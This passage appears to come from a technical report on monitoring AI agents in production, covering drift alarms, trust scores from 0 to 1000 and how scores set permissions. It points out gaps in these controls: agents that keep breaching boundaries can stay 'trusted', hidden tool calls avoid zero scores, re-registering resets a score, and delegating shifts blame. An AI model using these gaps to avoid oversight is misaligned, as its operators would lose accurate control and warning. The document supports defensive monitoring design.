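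where $x_i$ is 1 if the agent skipped the contract and 0 if it opened it, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda=1$, each skip multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each opened contract multiplies it by 0.9. At a skip rate of 10% the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.

Ville's inequality states that someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The company can therefore check after every invoice and raise an alarm at £20. Across 500 agents, it should expect at most 25 false alarms in total, however long it keeps monitoring, instead of 25 a day.

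If the agent's skip rate doubled to 20% on the first day of monitoring, the wealth would typically reach £20 after about 68 invoices. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet below 5%, the company could raise the threshold to £10,000 (500 × £20). Reaching it would take about 209 invoices, or one day's work for this agent. An agent that handles five invoices a day would need six weeks instead of two.

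The size of the bet, $\lambda$, affects how soon the alarm detects slow drift. With $\lambda=1$, the company usually loses money until the skip rate passes 14%. If the rate rises by half a point a week, the alarm goes off in about week 17. With $\lambda=0.2$ it goes off in week 5, but detecting a sudden doubling of the rate takes about 177 invoices instead of 68.

Long healthy periods are also a problem because the company keeps losing small bets and has to win the money back after a real change. One solution is to reset the wealth to £1 whenever it falls below that, much as a CUSUM chart never goes below zero. The company then loses the lifetime guarantee and can control only the average time between false alarms. Li's test instead sets each bet from past results, so the bets stay small while nothing seems wrong.

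Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM. It kept to its intended false alarm rate, but when the grader really did become more lenient, it detected the change only 8% of the time. This result covers one type of change in Li's own comparison, so it doesn't show that CUSUM charts are generally weak.

### Controlling false alarms across many tests

A company usually tests several measures per agent. With 12 measures and 500 agents, it would run 6,000 tests a day and expect 300 false alarms at the 5% level.

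Averaging everything into one test would reduce false alarms, but it could hide a problem that affects only one kind of task. When Li inserted a mild decline into a single topic, separate tests for each topic detected it, but a test on all topics together never did, even when the strong grader scored 30% of the items.

Instead of trying to prevent every false alarm, the company can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure puts the $m$ p-values in order, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest $i$ for which

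$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i\,q}{m},$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the company will accept. It then flags the agents with the $i$ smallest p-values.

Suppose 10 of the 500 agents have changed. Testing each agent at the 5% level would flag about 25 of the unchanged agents, so at least 70% of the alarms would be false. With $q=10\%$, the p-value cut-off is 0.0002 if only one agent is flagged and 0.002 if ten are. If all ten changed agents have p-values below 0.002, the procedure flags them and about one unchanged agent.

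The guarantee applies to each day's tests separately, so each day when nothing has changed carries up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. An unusually busy Monday can also affect hundreds of agents at once, and the standard guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between agents.

The company can use the betting wealth instead of p-values. It flags the $i$ agents with the most wealth if each has at least £$m/(iq)$, which is £5,000 for one agent or £500 each for ten. This controls the false discovery rate however the agents' results depend on each other, but it usually detects fewer real changes than using p-values.

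### Separating shared from individual causes

Dependence between agents is also useful evidence. Suppose 40 of the 120 agents on one provider's model raise an alarm on the same day, but only 2 of the other 380 do. If the provider made no difference, the 42 alarms would split roughly 10 to 32. The formula for comparing two rates gives

$$z = \frac{0.333-0.005}{\sqrt{0.084 \times 0.916 \times \left(\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{380}\right)}} \approx 11.3.$$

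The chance of at least 40 of the 42 alarms falling in this group, calculated exactly, is about 3 in $10^{25}$. This assumes the alarms are independent, but coincidence could not plausibly explain the split.

Now suppose the order database starts timing out. It serves 200 agents, spread evenly across providers, and 170 agents raise an alarm.

| Case and grouping | Alarms in the group | Alarms elsewhere |
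|---|---|---|
| First case, by provider | 40 of 120 (33%) | 2 of 380 (0.5%) |
| Database fault, by provider | 41 of 120 (34%) | 129 of 380 (34%) |
| Database fault, by use of the database | 166 of 200 (83%) | 4 of 300 (1%) |

The alarm rate is the same for both groups of providers, but very different for agents that use the database and those that don't. If the company looked only at the 120 agents, it might wrongly blame their provider.

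A database fault would also look like a provider fault if most of the agents that use the database ran on one provider's model. To distinguish the two, the company should compare agents that use the database but run on different providers' models. In the first case, it should also check whether the 120 agents share a prompt, a cloud region or a recent harness update. A separate test of the provider's model, such as the border-input method of Chauvin and colleagues, can help, but only if the company collected reference answers before the change.

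The 80 agents on the same provider that raised no alarm may have changed too. A fall of half a standard error is hard to detect in one agent, but if all 120 agents fall by that much and their daily variations are independent, their average falls by 5.5 of its own standard errors (0.5 × √120). So it makes sense to keep a chart for each provider and each important tool as well as for each agent.

A grader model is another possible shared cause. If one grader scores the whole fleet and becomes stricter, every agent seems to get worse. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes tracking output quality, often with a grader, as the most common way to monitor drift in language model applications.

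Li has the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already marked. The agents can't affect those scores, so a change in them suggests that the grader has changed. If the agents' scores and the fixed items' scores both trigger alarms, the method attributes the change to the grader unless the fixed items' alarm came much later.

Li tested this with two real changes to a grader. The method identified a switch to another model version in all 60 runs. It correctly identified a stricter grading prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. But if the agents and the grader change at about the same time, the method is designed to identify only the grader as the cause.

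Agents that use one another's output can also fail together. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend recording these dependencies as a graph. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. Their method blocks every dependent agent by design, so the simulation doesn't show how often real failures spread. But when several alarms occur together, the graph helps the company find the agent to check first.

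### Fixed limits and learned baselines

The behaviour monitor in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses fixed limits instead of a baseline. By default, it quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds, 20 failed calls in a row or 10 denied requests to use a capability, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*.

These limits need no training data and can stop a runaway agent within a minute, but they miss most drift. An agent that does 200 tasks a day with 20 calls each makes about three calls a minute, so its activity could rise thirtyfold without reaching the limit.

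The failure limit is just as insensitive, because one success resets the count. If half of an agent's calls failed at random, it would make about 2.1 million calls on average before 20 failed in a row. At 4,000 calls a day, that would take 17 months.

The limit on denials has the opposite problem. Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* sets no time window for the count and resets it only when the agent leaves quarantine. An agent denied once a week would therefore enter quarantine every ten weeks even if its behaviour never changed.

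The monitor also tracks each agent separately. If a shared tool failed for two hours, it could quarantine every agent that kept retrying, release them after 15 minutes and quarantine them again after 20 more failures. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* instead requires a person to reinstate a quarantined agent and deducts 500 points from one component of the agent's trust score. Under that rule, a false alarm could do lasting harm, so a company that uses the toolkit should decide which rule applies.

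The toolkit has two other detectors that compare agents with their past behaviour. One, described in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, measures how far an agent's call rate over 60 seconds is above normal, with a default threshold of 2.5 standard deviations. If call rates were normally distributed and the company checked every minute, an agent whose behaviour hadn't changed would exceed this threshold about nine times a day, and the whole fleet would exceed it about 4,500 times a day. The detector combines this signal with others before it recommends quarantine, so most of these spikes might have no effect.

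The other, which Microsoft calls regime detection, calculates the KL divergence between an agent's recent and historical actions and raises an alert above 0.5. In the earlier example, refunds replaced some lookups, rising from 10% to 25% of calls. The change was clear after 200 calls, but the KL divergence is only 0.10. Refunds would have to reach about 47% of calls to trigger an alert, or 40% if the software uses base-2 logarithms.

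The same threshold can be too sensitive when there is little data. An unchanged agent that divides its calls evenly among ten tools would average a divergence of 0.53 over ten recent calls. The tutorial doesn't specify how many actions count as recent, so a company should test the threshold on its own healthy agents first.

Learned baselines adapt better to different agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent to set a baseline, then updating it weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that with a baseline frozen at deployment, every day will eventually be flagged as abnormal, and that staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them.

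AWS also presents learned baselines as a way to detect gradual shifts. Rolling updates to the baseline can hide these shifts, so the company using the agent should also keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has reviewed the agent's work. Fixed limits are still useful for actions that should never happen, such as the invoice agent paying an unapproved supplier.

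## How a score from 0 to 1000 is computed

A trust score sums up an agent's record over time, whereas an alarm marks a single moment. The main example here is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which runs its behaviour monitor alongside such a score. The toolkit is open source under the MIT licence (Microsoft, 2026), so anyone can check the arithmetic. Its versions for several programming languages don't all calculate the score the same way, so this section starts with the rules in Microsoft's Python tutorial.

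### Five dimensions and a moving average

The score combines five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Whether the agent's actions followed the company's policies |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether it stayed within its permitted boundaries |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether whoever receives its work accepts it |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Whether it kept to its budget of tokens and computing time |
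| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Whether its connections with other agents succeeded |

Each event produces a signal $v$ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) for one dimension. The dimension has a value $s$ from 0 to 100, which the software updates with an exponential moving average:

$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,s_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times 100v.$$

The total is ten times the weighted average. If $P$, $S$, $Q$, $R$ and $C$ are the values for policy, security, quality, resources and collaboration,

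$$T = 10\,(0.25P + 0.25S + 0.20Q + 0.15R + 0.15C).$$

A new agent starts at 500, the total if every dimension starts at 50. Agents below 200 are "untrusted", those from 200 to 399 are "probationary", those from 400 to 699 are "standard", those from 700 to 899 are "trusted", and those at 900 or above are "verified partners". By default, the software issues a warning if an agent's score is below 500 and revokes the agent if it is below 300.

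Most signals are either 0 or 1, but resource efficiency can fall in between. For both tokens and time, the toolkit's Rust code divides the agent's budget by what it used and caps the result at 1, so staying under budget earns nothing extra. It then averages the two results. An agent that used twice its token budget but finished on time would get 0.75.

### What happens to an agent that breaks the rules

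Suppose the refund agent has a perfect 1000 and then opens a file outside its permitted boundaries. Its security value falls from 100 to 90, and its total falls by 25 points to 975. If every later security event is also a breach and nothing else changes, the total after $n$ breaches is

$$T_n = 750 + 250 \times 0.9^n.$$

This gives about 898 after five breaches in a row, when the agent drops from "verified partner" to "trusted". The total then approaches 750 and never goes lower, so the agent stays "trusted" however many files it opens. Each breach also takes off fewer points than the one before, from 25 for the first to fewer than 10 for the tenth.

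An agent's score recovers quickly after a breach. Each later event within the boundaries restores a tenth of what is still missing, so 22 such events restore about 90%. An agent that kept breaching its boundaries once in every 20 security events would never score below 971 and would always be a verified partner.

Revocation is also hard to trigger. An agent could break a policy, breach a boundary and have its work rejected at every opportunity, but keep to its budget and connect properly with other agents. Its total would fall towards 300 but never below it, so the software would never revoke it on the score alone.

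The rules for completed tasks are lenient in another way. A success counts as a good signal for both output quality and policy compliance, while a failure counts as a bad signal only for output quality. The tutorial justifies this by noting that an agent can fail a task while following every policy. But an agent can also complete a task by breaking a policy, and the software would still count the success as compliance.

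If only task results come in, policy compliance eventually rises to 100 for any agent that sometimes succeeds, and output quality settles around the success rate. For a success rate $p$ above zero, the total settles around

$$T \approx 525 + 200p.$$

An agent that fails half its tasks therefore ends up with a score near 625, and one that fails 90% of them ends up near 545. Both score higher than a new agent with no failures. If an agent fails every task from its first day, its score falls toward 400 but stays above it, which triggers a warning but keeps the agent in the standard tier.

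A new agent that succeeds at every task passes 700 after 21 tasks. It may need fewer, because the tutorial's sample code for connecting the monitor to the score counts every tool call that runs without an error as a successful task. At 20 calls per task, a new agent could become "trusted" on the first call of its second task. The agent that returned the wrong readmission rates would have gained points with this code, since its query ran without an error.

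The maximum score an agent can reach depends on which signals the company records. An agent that works alone sends no collaboration signals, so its score for that dimension stays at 50 and its total can't pass 925. If the company doesn't record resource use either, the limit is 850, and the agent can't become a verified partner.

### What the code does differently

The Rust code in the Agent Governance Toolkit's *agentmesh 3.7.0* uses the same moving average, but it takes an unweighted average of whichever of the five dimensions have at least one signal. The table compares the results. The first two rows assume signals in all five dimensions, and the others assume that the company records only task results, in the way the tutorial describes.

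| Case | Tutorial's rules | Rust code |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent after one breach | 975 | 980 |
| Perfect agent after endless breaches | Approaches 750 | Approaches 800 |
| New agent after 16 successful tasks | 683 | 907 |
| Agent that fails half its tasks | About 625 | About 750 |
| New agent after nine failed tasks | 439 | 194 |

The new agent with 16 successes would be "standard" under the tutorial's rules and a verified partner under the Rust code's. The agent with nine failures would get a warning under the tutorial's rules, but the Rust code would revoke it because the code's revocation threshold is 200.

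Averaging only the recorded dimensions can also lower an agent's score when it behaves well. An agent with 100 for policy compliance, 100 for output quality and no other signals has a total of 1000. If it then has its first security event and stays within its boundaries, the new dimension starts at 50 and rises to 55, which lowers the total to 850. This 150-point drop is six times what the tutorial's rules deduct for a breach.

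The Rust code marks an agent as revoked in its internal record, but no public function in the module reads or removes this mark. A company would itself have to compare the score with the threshold.

Other pages show more methods. In an example on the package page for AgentMesh, the component that keeps the scores, an agent rises from 820 to 838 by gaining 10 points for policy compliance, 5 for completing its task and 3 for having no violations. At 18 points per task, a new agent would reach 1000 in 28 tasks. A sample report in Microsoft's *trust score calibration* guide has four components (compliance, task success, behaviour and identity) instead of five.

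The tier boundaries also vary. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) says the software sorts agents into "execution rings", modelled on a processor's privilege levels, with boundaries at 400, 700 and 900. A Japanese guide to the .NET version, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, puts the lowest boundary at 500.

| Part of the toolkit | Tier boundaries | Revocation | An agent with 450 is |
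|---|---|---|---|
| Python tutorial | 200, 400, 700, 900 | Below 300 | Standard |
| Rust code, version 3.7.0 | 300, 500, 700, 900 | Below 200 | Probationary |
| .NET guide, version 3.5.0 | 500, 700, 900 | Not given | Restricted, needs approval |
| Execution rings | 400, 700, 900 | Not given | In Ring 2, with standard tools |

The tutorial's thresholds are inconsistent. Its software revokes agents that score below 300, but the probationary tier goes down to 200, so an agent can become "untrusted" only after the software has revoked it.

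Two draft specifications from Microsoft, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) and the earlier *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, cover trust scoring and require every language version of the toolkit to conform to them. Yet the tutorial and the Rust code use different default tiers. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because the toolkit is still a public preview and companies can change many settings. But a company that records a score of 450 should also record the version and settings that produced it.

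### Averages, caps and zeros

An agent that breaches its boundaries constantly can stay at 750 because the toolkit uses an arithmetic mean, in which good values make up for bad ones. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the values instead of adding them:

$$T = 1000 \prod_d \left(\frac{s_d}{100}\right)^{w_d},$$

where $s_d$ is the value of dimension $d$ and $w_d$ is its weight. The table applies both to an agent that is perfect except for its breaches.

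| Breaches in a row | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975 | 974 |
| 5 | 898 | 877 |
| 22 | 775 | 560 |
| 44 | 752 | 314 |
| No end | Approaches 750 | Approaches 0 |

The two scores barely differ after one breach, but with the geometric mean the software would revoke the agent after 46 breaches. The drawback of the geometric mean is that any dimension, including resource efficiency, can pull the total to zero. An agent that was honest and accurate but always far over budget would end up with almost the same score as one that leaked data.

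The other designs keep the arithmetic mean or a simple sum and add special rules for serious failures. In AWS's score, safety has a weight of 20%. If each action counts as either safe or unsafe and the score is a plain average over the latest 50, one unsafe action lowers the score by 0.4 points. An agent with only unsafe actions could still score 80 out of 100, which is in the "trusted" tier. AWS demotes such an agent as soon as its safety value falls below a separate floor.

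Staff can also lower an agent's safety value by rejecting actions it proposes. If they reject 30% of them, AWS caps the value at 70. With full marks elsewhere, the agent would still score 94, enough to stay in the most autonomous tier. Whether the rejections have any effect then depends on where the company sets the floor.

A cap can also apply to the total. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores the trace of a finished task on ten modules, each from 0 to 100. Instruction integrity (whether the user's request stayed free of tampering) and tool correctness have weights of 0.15 each. Planning, tool selection, tool invocation and alignment have weights of 0.10 each, memory, tool faithfulness and security have 0.08 each, and execution integrity has 0.06. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or lower, the total can't exceed 30.

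Because of the cap, a small change in one value can sharply lower the total. An agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else scores 94.4, but with 29.9 for security it scores 30. A grader model helps produce many of these values, so a tiny difference in its grading could move the total by about 64 points.

The cap is also easier to avoid than it looks, because the security value is an average across six types of attack, with weights of 20% each for jailbreaks and memory poisoning and 15% for each of the others. Suppose an agent fails completely against jailbreaks, memory poisoning and two other types, but resists the remaining two perfectly. Its security value is exactly 30, so the cap doesn't apply and its total can still be 94.4. The cap would work better if it depended on the value for each type of attack rather than on the average.

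Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks each, and the cap caused most of the gap between the top two. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6. GPT-5's score was capped at 30 on two tasks, one with malicious instructions hidden in an email and one with a jailbreak. On the other seven tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6 and GPT-5 averaged 95.0. Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the grader, so different results on the two capped tasks could have closed most of the gap.

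The same experiment shows that a cap may not lower the score for the failure it was meant to penalise. On the email task, the framework classified Claude Sonnet 5 as having understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, yet gave it a score of 91. It classified GPT-5 as having avoided the attack only through incompetence and gave it 30. The classification may be unreliable, since the framework also labelled both models as carrying out malicious instructions on a travel task that contained no attack.

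Red Hat uses the strictest rule. Its *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which compares an agent's behaviour with its declared skills. AgentTrust sends the agent requests that are inside those skills, clearly outside them, or just beyond them. For a weather agent, these might be requests to give today's weather in Paris, schedule a meeting, and give last winter's snowfall in Boston.

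A grader model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the software then adjusts the score using the trace. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, it loses half the score for that reply. If it answered from the model's general knowledge when it should have looked up the weather, the reply scores zero. If it used an undeclared tool even once, its entire trust score becomes zero.

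The last rule is needed because an agent can misbehave and still produce text that looks fine. It might call an undeclared tool and then politely refuse the request, and a grader that read only the refusal would give it a high score.

However, a rule based on a single event makes the score depend on the length of the test. If an agent has a 1% chance of using an undeclared tool on each request, it has a 39% chance of scoring zero after 50 requests and an 87% chance after 200. Red Hat would have to give every agent the same number of requests, or the agents it tested most would look worst. It also can't apply the rule unless it can read the agent's tool calls, so an agent that hides them can't get a zero this way.

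The designs also treat failed tool calls differently. Red Hat leaves them out of the score because they reflect the service behind the tool. Microsoft's sample code counts them as failed tasks until the monitor quarantines the agent. If the order database went down, 19 failed calls in a row would take about 173 points off a refund agent with a perfect record, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The 20th would trigger quarantine, which the code records as a policy violation.

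### Adding up risks

*KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) produces a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. It assesses what an agent could do before assessing what it has done. The score starts at 5, and features of the agent's configuration add points. For instance, each tool that can write data adds 4, and running without human oversight adds 30.

An agent that can run code and also control the operating system gets points for both, because the combination is more dangerous than either alone. For data, only the most sensitive kind counts. An agent that handles medical records gets no extra points for also handling internal memos and confidential contracts, because handling all three doesn't make it three times as risky.

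KYA then multiplies the sum when certain features occur together:

$$\text{Risk} = \min\Bigl(100,\; A \times \min\bigl(2,\; \textstyle\prod_i m_i\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $A$ is the sum of the points, and each $m_i$ is a multiplier of at least 1. An agent that runs code and takes input from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, because a user might trick it into running something harmful. In one of Quadri's examples, this raises the score from 63 ("high") to 94 ("critical"). The multipliers change the risk level in two of the six examples. Two others are already critical before multiplying, so their level can't rise.

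In another of the paper's examples, the score doesn't seem to match the listed factors. A bank's risk review agent has factors of 6, 12, 20 and 30 points and a multiplier of 1.25, which give 85 (critical), but the paper reports 77 (high). KYA can subtract points for evidence such as audits, so the example may leave out some of these deductions.

A second part of the risk score covers misbehaviour, such as attempts to use forbidden tools or leaks of private data:

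$$\text{Misbehaviour} = \min\Bigl(50,\; \sum_k w_k \log_2(1+c_k)\Bigr),$$

where $c_k$ is the number of events of type $k$ in the past 24 hours by default, and $w_k$ is the weight of that type. The logarithm keeps one very active agent from reaching the maximum through volume alone. One event contributes $w_k$, while ten contribute only about 3.5 times as much.

Quadri argues that the logarithm makes varied misbehaviour count for more than repetition, so that one forbidden tool call and one leak look worse than ten forbidden tool calls. With equal weights, however, the first agent would score 2 and the second about 3.5, so the ten calls would look worse. The claim holds only if a leak has at least about two and a half times the weight of a forbidden call. A leak probably should have that much weight, but the logarithm alone doesn't provide it.

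KYA keeps a separate trust score, which starts at 50 out of 100 and drops by a fixed amount for each offence: 3 points for a forbidden tool call, 10 for a data leak, and 15 for an attempt to reach another customer's system. Three such attempts lower a new agent's score from 50 to 5, and KYA blocks any agent below 15. Under the rules in Microsoft's tutorial, three boundary breaches lower a new agent's score from 500 to 466, which leaves it in the standard tier. KYA's deductions stay the same when an agent repeats an offence, whereas deductions under a moving average shrink.

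### How long a score remembers

With a moving average, the factor of 0.1 determines how quickly the past fades. A smaller factor, such as 0.01, would make each breach cost 2.5 points instead of 25, but the loss would last about ten times as long. If $\alpha$ is the factor, a perfect agent's score $k$ signals after a single breach is lower by

$$250\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k.$$

These losses always add up to 250, whatever the factor. A plain average over 50 events gives the same total, because the agent loses 5 points for each of 50 events. Changing the length of memory therefore changes how large the loss is at first and how long it lasts, but not the total. To make a breach count for more overall, a company needs a higher weight, a cap, or a penalty for bad events that is larger than the reward for good ones. AWS does the last of these in one case, by doubling the penalty when an agent fails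 after claiming to be confident.

A short memory also makes the score fluctuate more. Under the tutorial's rules, an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks, with no other signals, would average 685, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. It would score above 700, and so count as "trusted", roughly a fifth of the time, even if its behaviour never changed. With a factor of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 6 points and the agent would rarely score above 700, but the score would take around 70 signals instead of seven to reflect half of a real change.

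Both the moving average and AWS's window are measured in events rather than days. If a busy agent took 4,000 steps a day and each produced a security signal, it would recover 90% of the score it lost to a breach in about eight minutes. An agent that did five tasks a day, with one signal each, would need more than four days. The busy agent has more opportunities to do harm, yet its breach mostly disappears from the score before anyone is likely to look. The company could avoid this by also recording the date of the last serious breach.

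The toolkit uses hours only to lower the score of an agent with no positive signals, which loses 2 points per hour. mosiddi argues that trust needs to be demonstrated continually. This argument has some merit, because the model or the data behind an idle agent may have changed since anyone last checked.

The amount is hard to defend, though. If an agent with a score of 1000 finished work at 6 p.m. on Friday and started again at 8 a.m. on Monday, it would lose 124 points and fall to 876. Five boundary breaches in a row would lower its score by only 102 points. After ten and a half idle days, it would score lower than a new agent with no record. A decay towards 500 would make more sense, since old evidence becomes less informative but doesn't become evidence of bad behaviour.

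In KYA, by contrast, an agent's trust score recovers as its offences get older. Neither approach measures what an agent does while it has no work, but KYA doesn't lower a refund agent's score because it received no requests over a weekend.

The toolkit's decay is applied by a component that keeps its own scores, so whether decay matters depends on how a company sets up the toolkit. The tutorial's complete example leaves that component out, and the Rust version of the component has no decay.

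### New agents and delegated work

A new agent starts at 500, before there is any evidence about its behaviour. That score lets it do useful work immediately, but also makes it look the same as an old agent with a long and mixed record. The toolkit can report how many signals each dimension has had, and a company should display this count next to the score.

A high starting score also makes it easy to discard a bad record. If the invoice agent's score has fallen to 350 and its team registers it again under a new identity, the score returns to 500. The company should link the new identity to the old one unless the agent has changed enough to need a new baseline.

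AWS starts every agent in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. An agent moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. This is more cautious, but the first permission to write data is still partly a guess, because an agent in the lowest tier can only read and list data, so those 50 actions provide no direct evidence about how well it writes data.

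The toolkit's pages are inconsistent about where new agents start. mosiddi writes that they start in the most restricted ring, for scores below 400, but the default score of 500 would put them one ring higher. In one example, the Japanese guide avoids the conflict by setting a new agent's score to 300 by hand.

When agents hand work to other agents, the toolkit's default policy limits a chain to three delegations, and an agent can pass on only permissions that it has. AWS applies the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. For example, if a fully autonomous agent and one on probation are in the same chain, a request to update a customer's record fails whichever of them makes it.

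Quadri worries about an agent that keeps a clean record by giving risky work to other agents. KYA therefore adds up to 25 points of risk to an agent that delegates to risky ones. When a helper misbehaves, KYA also deducts trust from the agent that gave it the work. This makes it harder for an agent to avoid blame by delegating, but an agent can lose trust for a fault in a helper that it had no way to detect.

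The toolkit can spread penalties even between agents that have only interacted. In the tutorial's example, a policy violation takes 50 points from one agent and 7.5 from a neighbour with which it has two recorded interactions. The Rust code would take only 0.3 points from the neighbour in the same case, because it scales the penalty by how often the two agents have interacted. A shared penalty makes sense if an attacker may have spread from one agent to the other, but less sense if the neighbour refused to go along with the violation.

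## Turning a score into permissions

A score has no effect on an agent until a company ties permissions to the score. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to access control from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to decide on a request. A criteria-based system grants access only if the request meets every condition for that resource. A score-based system adds up weighted evidence and grants access if the total is above the resource's threshold. If the total is below the threshold, the system may still grant more limited access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

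Tiers for agents mostly work in the second way. In AWS's design, the lowest tier lets the agent read and list. The second also lets it write, with a person approving high-risk actions. The third lets it execute and modify while staff review anomalies, and the top tier gives it full access with an audit afterwards. A gateway outside the agent checks every tool call against the current tier, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

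The permissions a threshold grants matter as much as the threshold itself. In Microsoft's toolkit, according to mosiddi, an agent with 900 points or more has full system access by default and can modify policies. Under the tutorial's rules, a previously perfect agent that began breaching its boundaries once in every 20 security events would keep that access. A separate rule might stop it, because the toolkit restricts any agent that violates policy in more than 1% of its actions. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a proposed design for companies that run agents, is stricter and lets no agent change the trust settings.

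### Agents near a threshold

Scores fluctuate even when behaviour doesn't change. In Microsoft's toolkit, random variation lifts an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks past 700, the threshold for "trusted" status, about once every 25 tasks. If permissions followed the score, such an agent doing 200 tasks a day would gain and lose "trusted" status about eight times a day. Whether it could issue a refund on its own would depend on how its last few tasks happened to go.

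The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the promotion threshold above the demotion threshold. AWS promotes an agent at 5 points above the bottom of the new tier and demotes it at the bottom. The equivalent margin in Microsoft's toolkit would be 50 points. The agent in the example would then need 750 for promotion and would never reach it, because task results alone can't raise its score above 725.

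With a margin, the score alone no longer determines what an agent may do. AWS's top tier starts at 91, so an agent needs 96 to enter it but stays there until its score falls below 91. Two agents that score 93 can therefore have different permissions. The margin would also keep the improved refund agent, which lost full autonomy after a model update, in the lower tier even if its consistency value recovered completely, because it would score only 95.25.

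### Slow promotion and immediate demotion

AWS's rule is to promote agents slowly and demote them immediately. An agent moves up only after its score has stayed above the threshold for a full window of 50 actions, but it moves down as soon as its safety value falls below the floor or an attempt to inject instructions is detected. A late demotion can let through a run of bad refunds, while a late promotion only takes up more of the approvers' time.

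AWS's promotion may not be very slow in practice. Each score is an average over 50 actions, so 50 scores in a row cover 99 actions. At 20 actions per task, that is about five tasks, which a busy agent finishes within an hour. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) instead requires an agent to spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. For each promotion, the agent must also pass all five checks, which cover performance, security, business value, past incidents and approval by named people.

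A minimum number of weeks doesn't guarantee much evidence, though. The last promotion requires eight weeks without a critical incident. An agent that did five tasks a day and caused such an incident in 1% of them would have about a 6% chance of a clean record. At 200 tasks a day, its chance would be practically zero. A company should therefore also require a minimum number of tasks of the kind the agent would do alone after the promotion.

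Some designs require a person's approval as well as evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for developing agents under human direction, requires proof of competence and a recorded human authorisation for promotion, but makes demotion automatic. Human approval can be weak evidence, though. The Cloud Security Alliance wants people to have accepted more than 95% of an agent's recommendations before it may act alone, but tired reviewers accept more, and its framework lists approval fatigue as a risk at that level.

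Immediate demotion makes false alarms disruptive, because the agent loses its permissions and has to earn them back. Restricting only some of the agent's tasks can limit the disruption. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, lowers an agent's autonomy only for the category of incident in which it has failed too often. *The Agentic Company OS* similarly sets trust separately for each skill. A sales agent might assess potential customers without supervision but only draft contract terms, even during the same call.

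*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further and sets separate limits on resources, amounts, delegation and approvals. Two agents' permissions then can't always be ranked on a single scale, because one agent may issue £40 refunds alone but not edit customer records, while another may do the reverse.

Permissions may also need to shrink when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed normal market conditions. Those tests no longer apply in a severe disruption, so the system might lower the agent's limits or let it only recommend trades, even though its record is as good as before. The change must also apply to actions already waiting, so if a limit falls while an order is queued, the system should check the order again before it takes effect. Shajari tested this on a simulated broker, which shows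 that the mechanism can work but not how well it would prevent harm.

### Sharp falls and slow declines

A demotion rule can react to how fast a score falls or to how low it is. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy called TRAP that reacts to speed. At each interval it calculates a readiness score,

$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R,$$

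where $T$ is trust, $S$ is stability and $R$ is risk, each between 0 and 1. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. TRAP then applies three rules in order:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already lower.
2. If readiness has been at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level.
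3. Otherwise the level stays the same.

For example, an agent with a readiness of 0.60 is at level 3. If its readiness drops to 0.30 in one interval, the agent goes straight to level 1 and needs six intervals back at 0.60 to return to level 3. If its readiness instead falls by 0.02 per interval for 15 intervals, it also reaches 0.30, but the agent is still at level 3.

The researchers compared TRAP with a symmetric policy, which moves one level at a time in either direction and always waits for three readings. They generated 100 traces of 100 intervals each, in which conditions got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. When the drop was abrupt, TRAP restricted the agent in the same interval on every trace, while the symmetric policy took 2 intervals. TRAP also began to restore authority an average of 10.7 intervals after recovery started, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric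 policy. But a larger share of TRAP's promotions came while trust was still below 0.60 (56% against 48%).

They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of the 20 in the bad period, in which the agent had more authority than its readiness justified.

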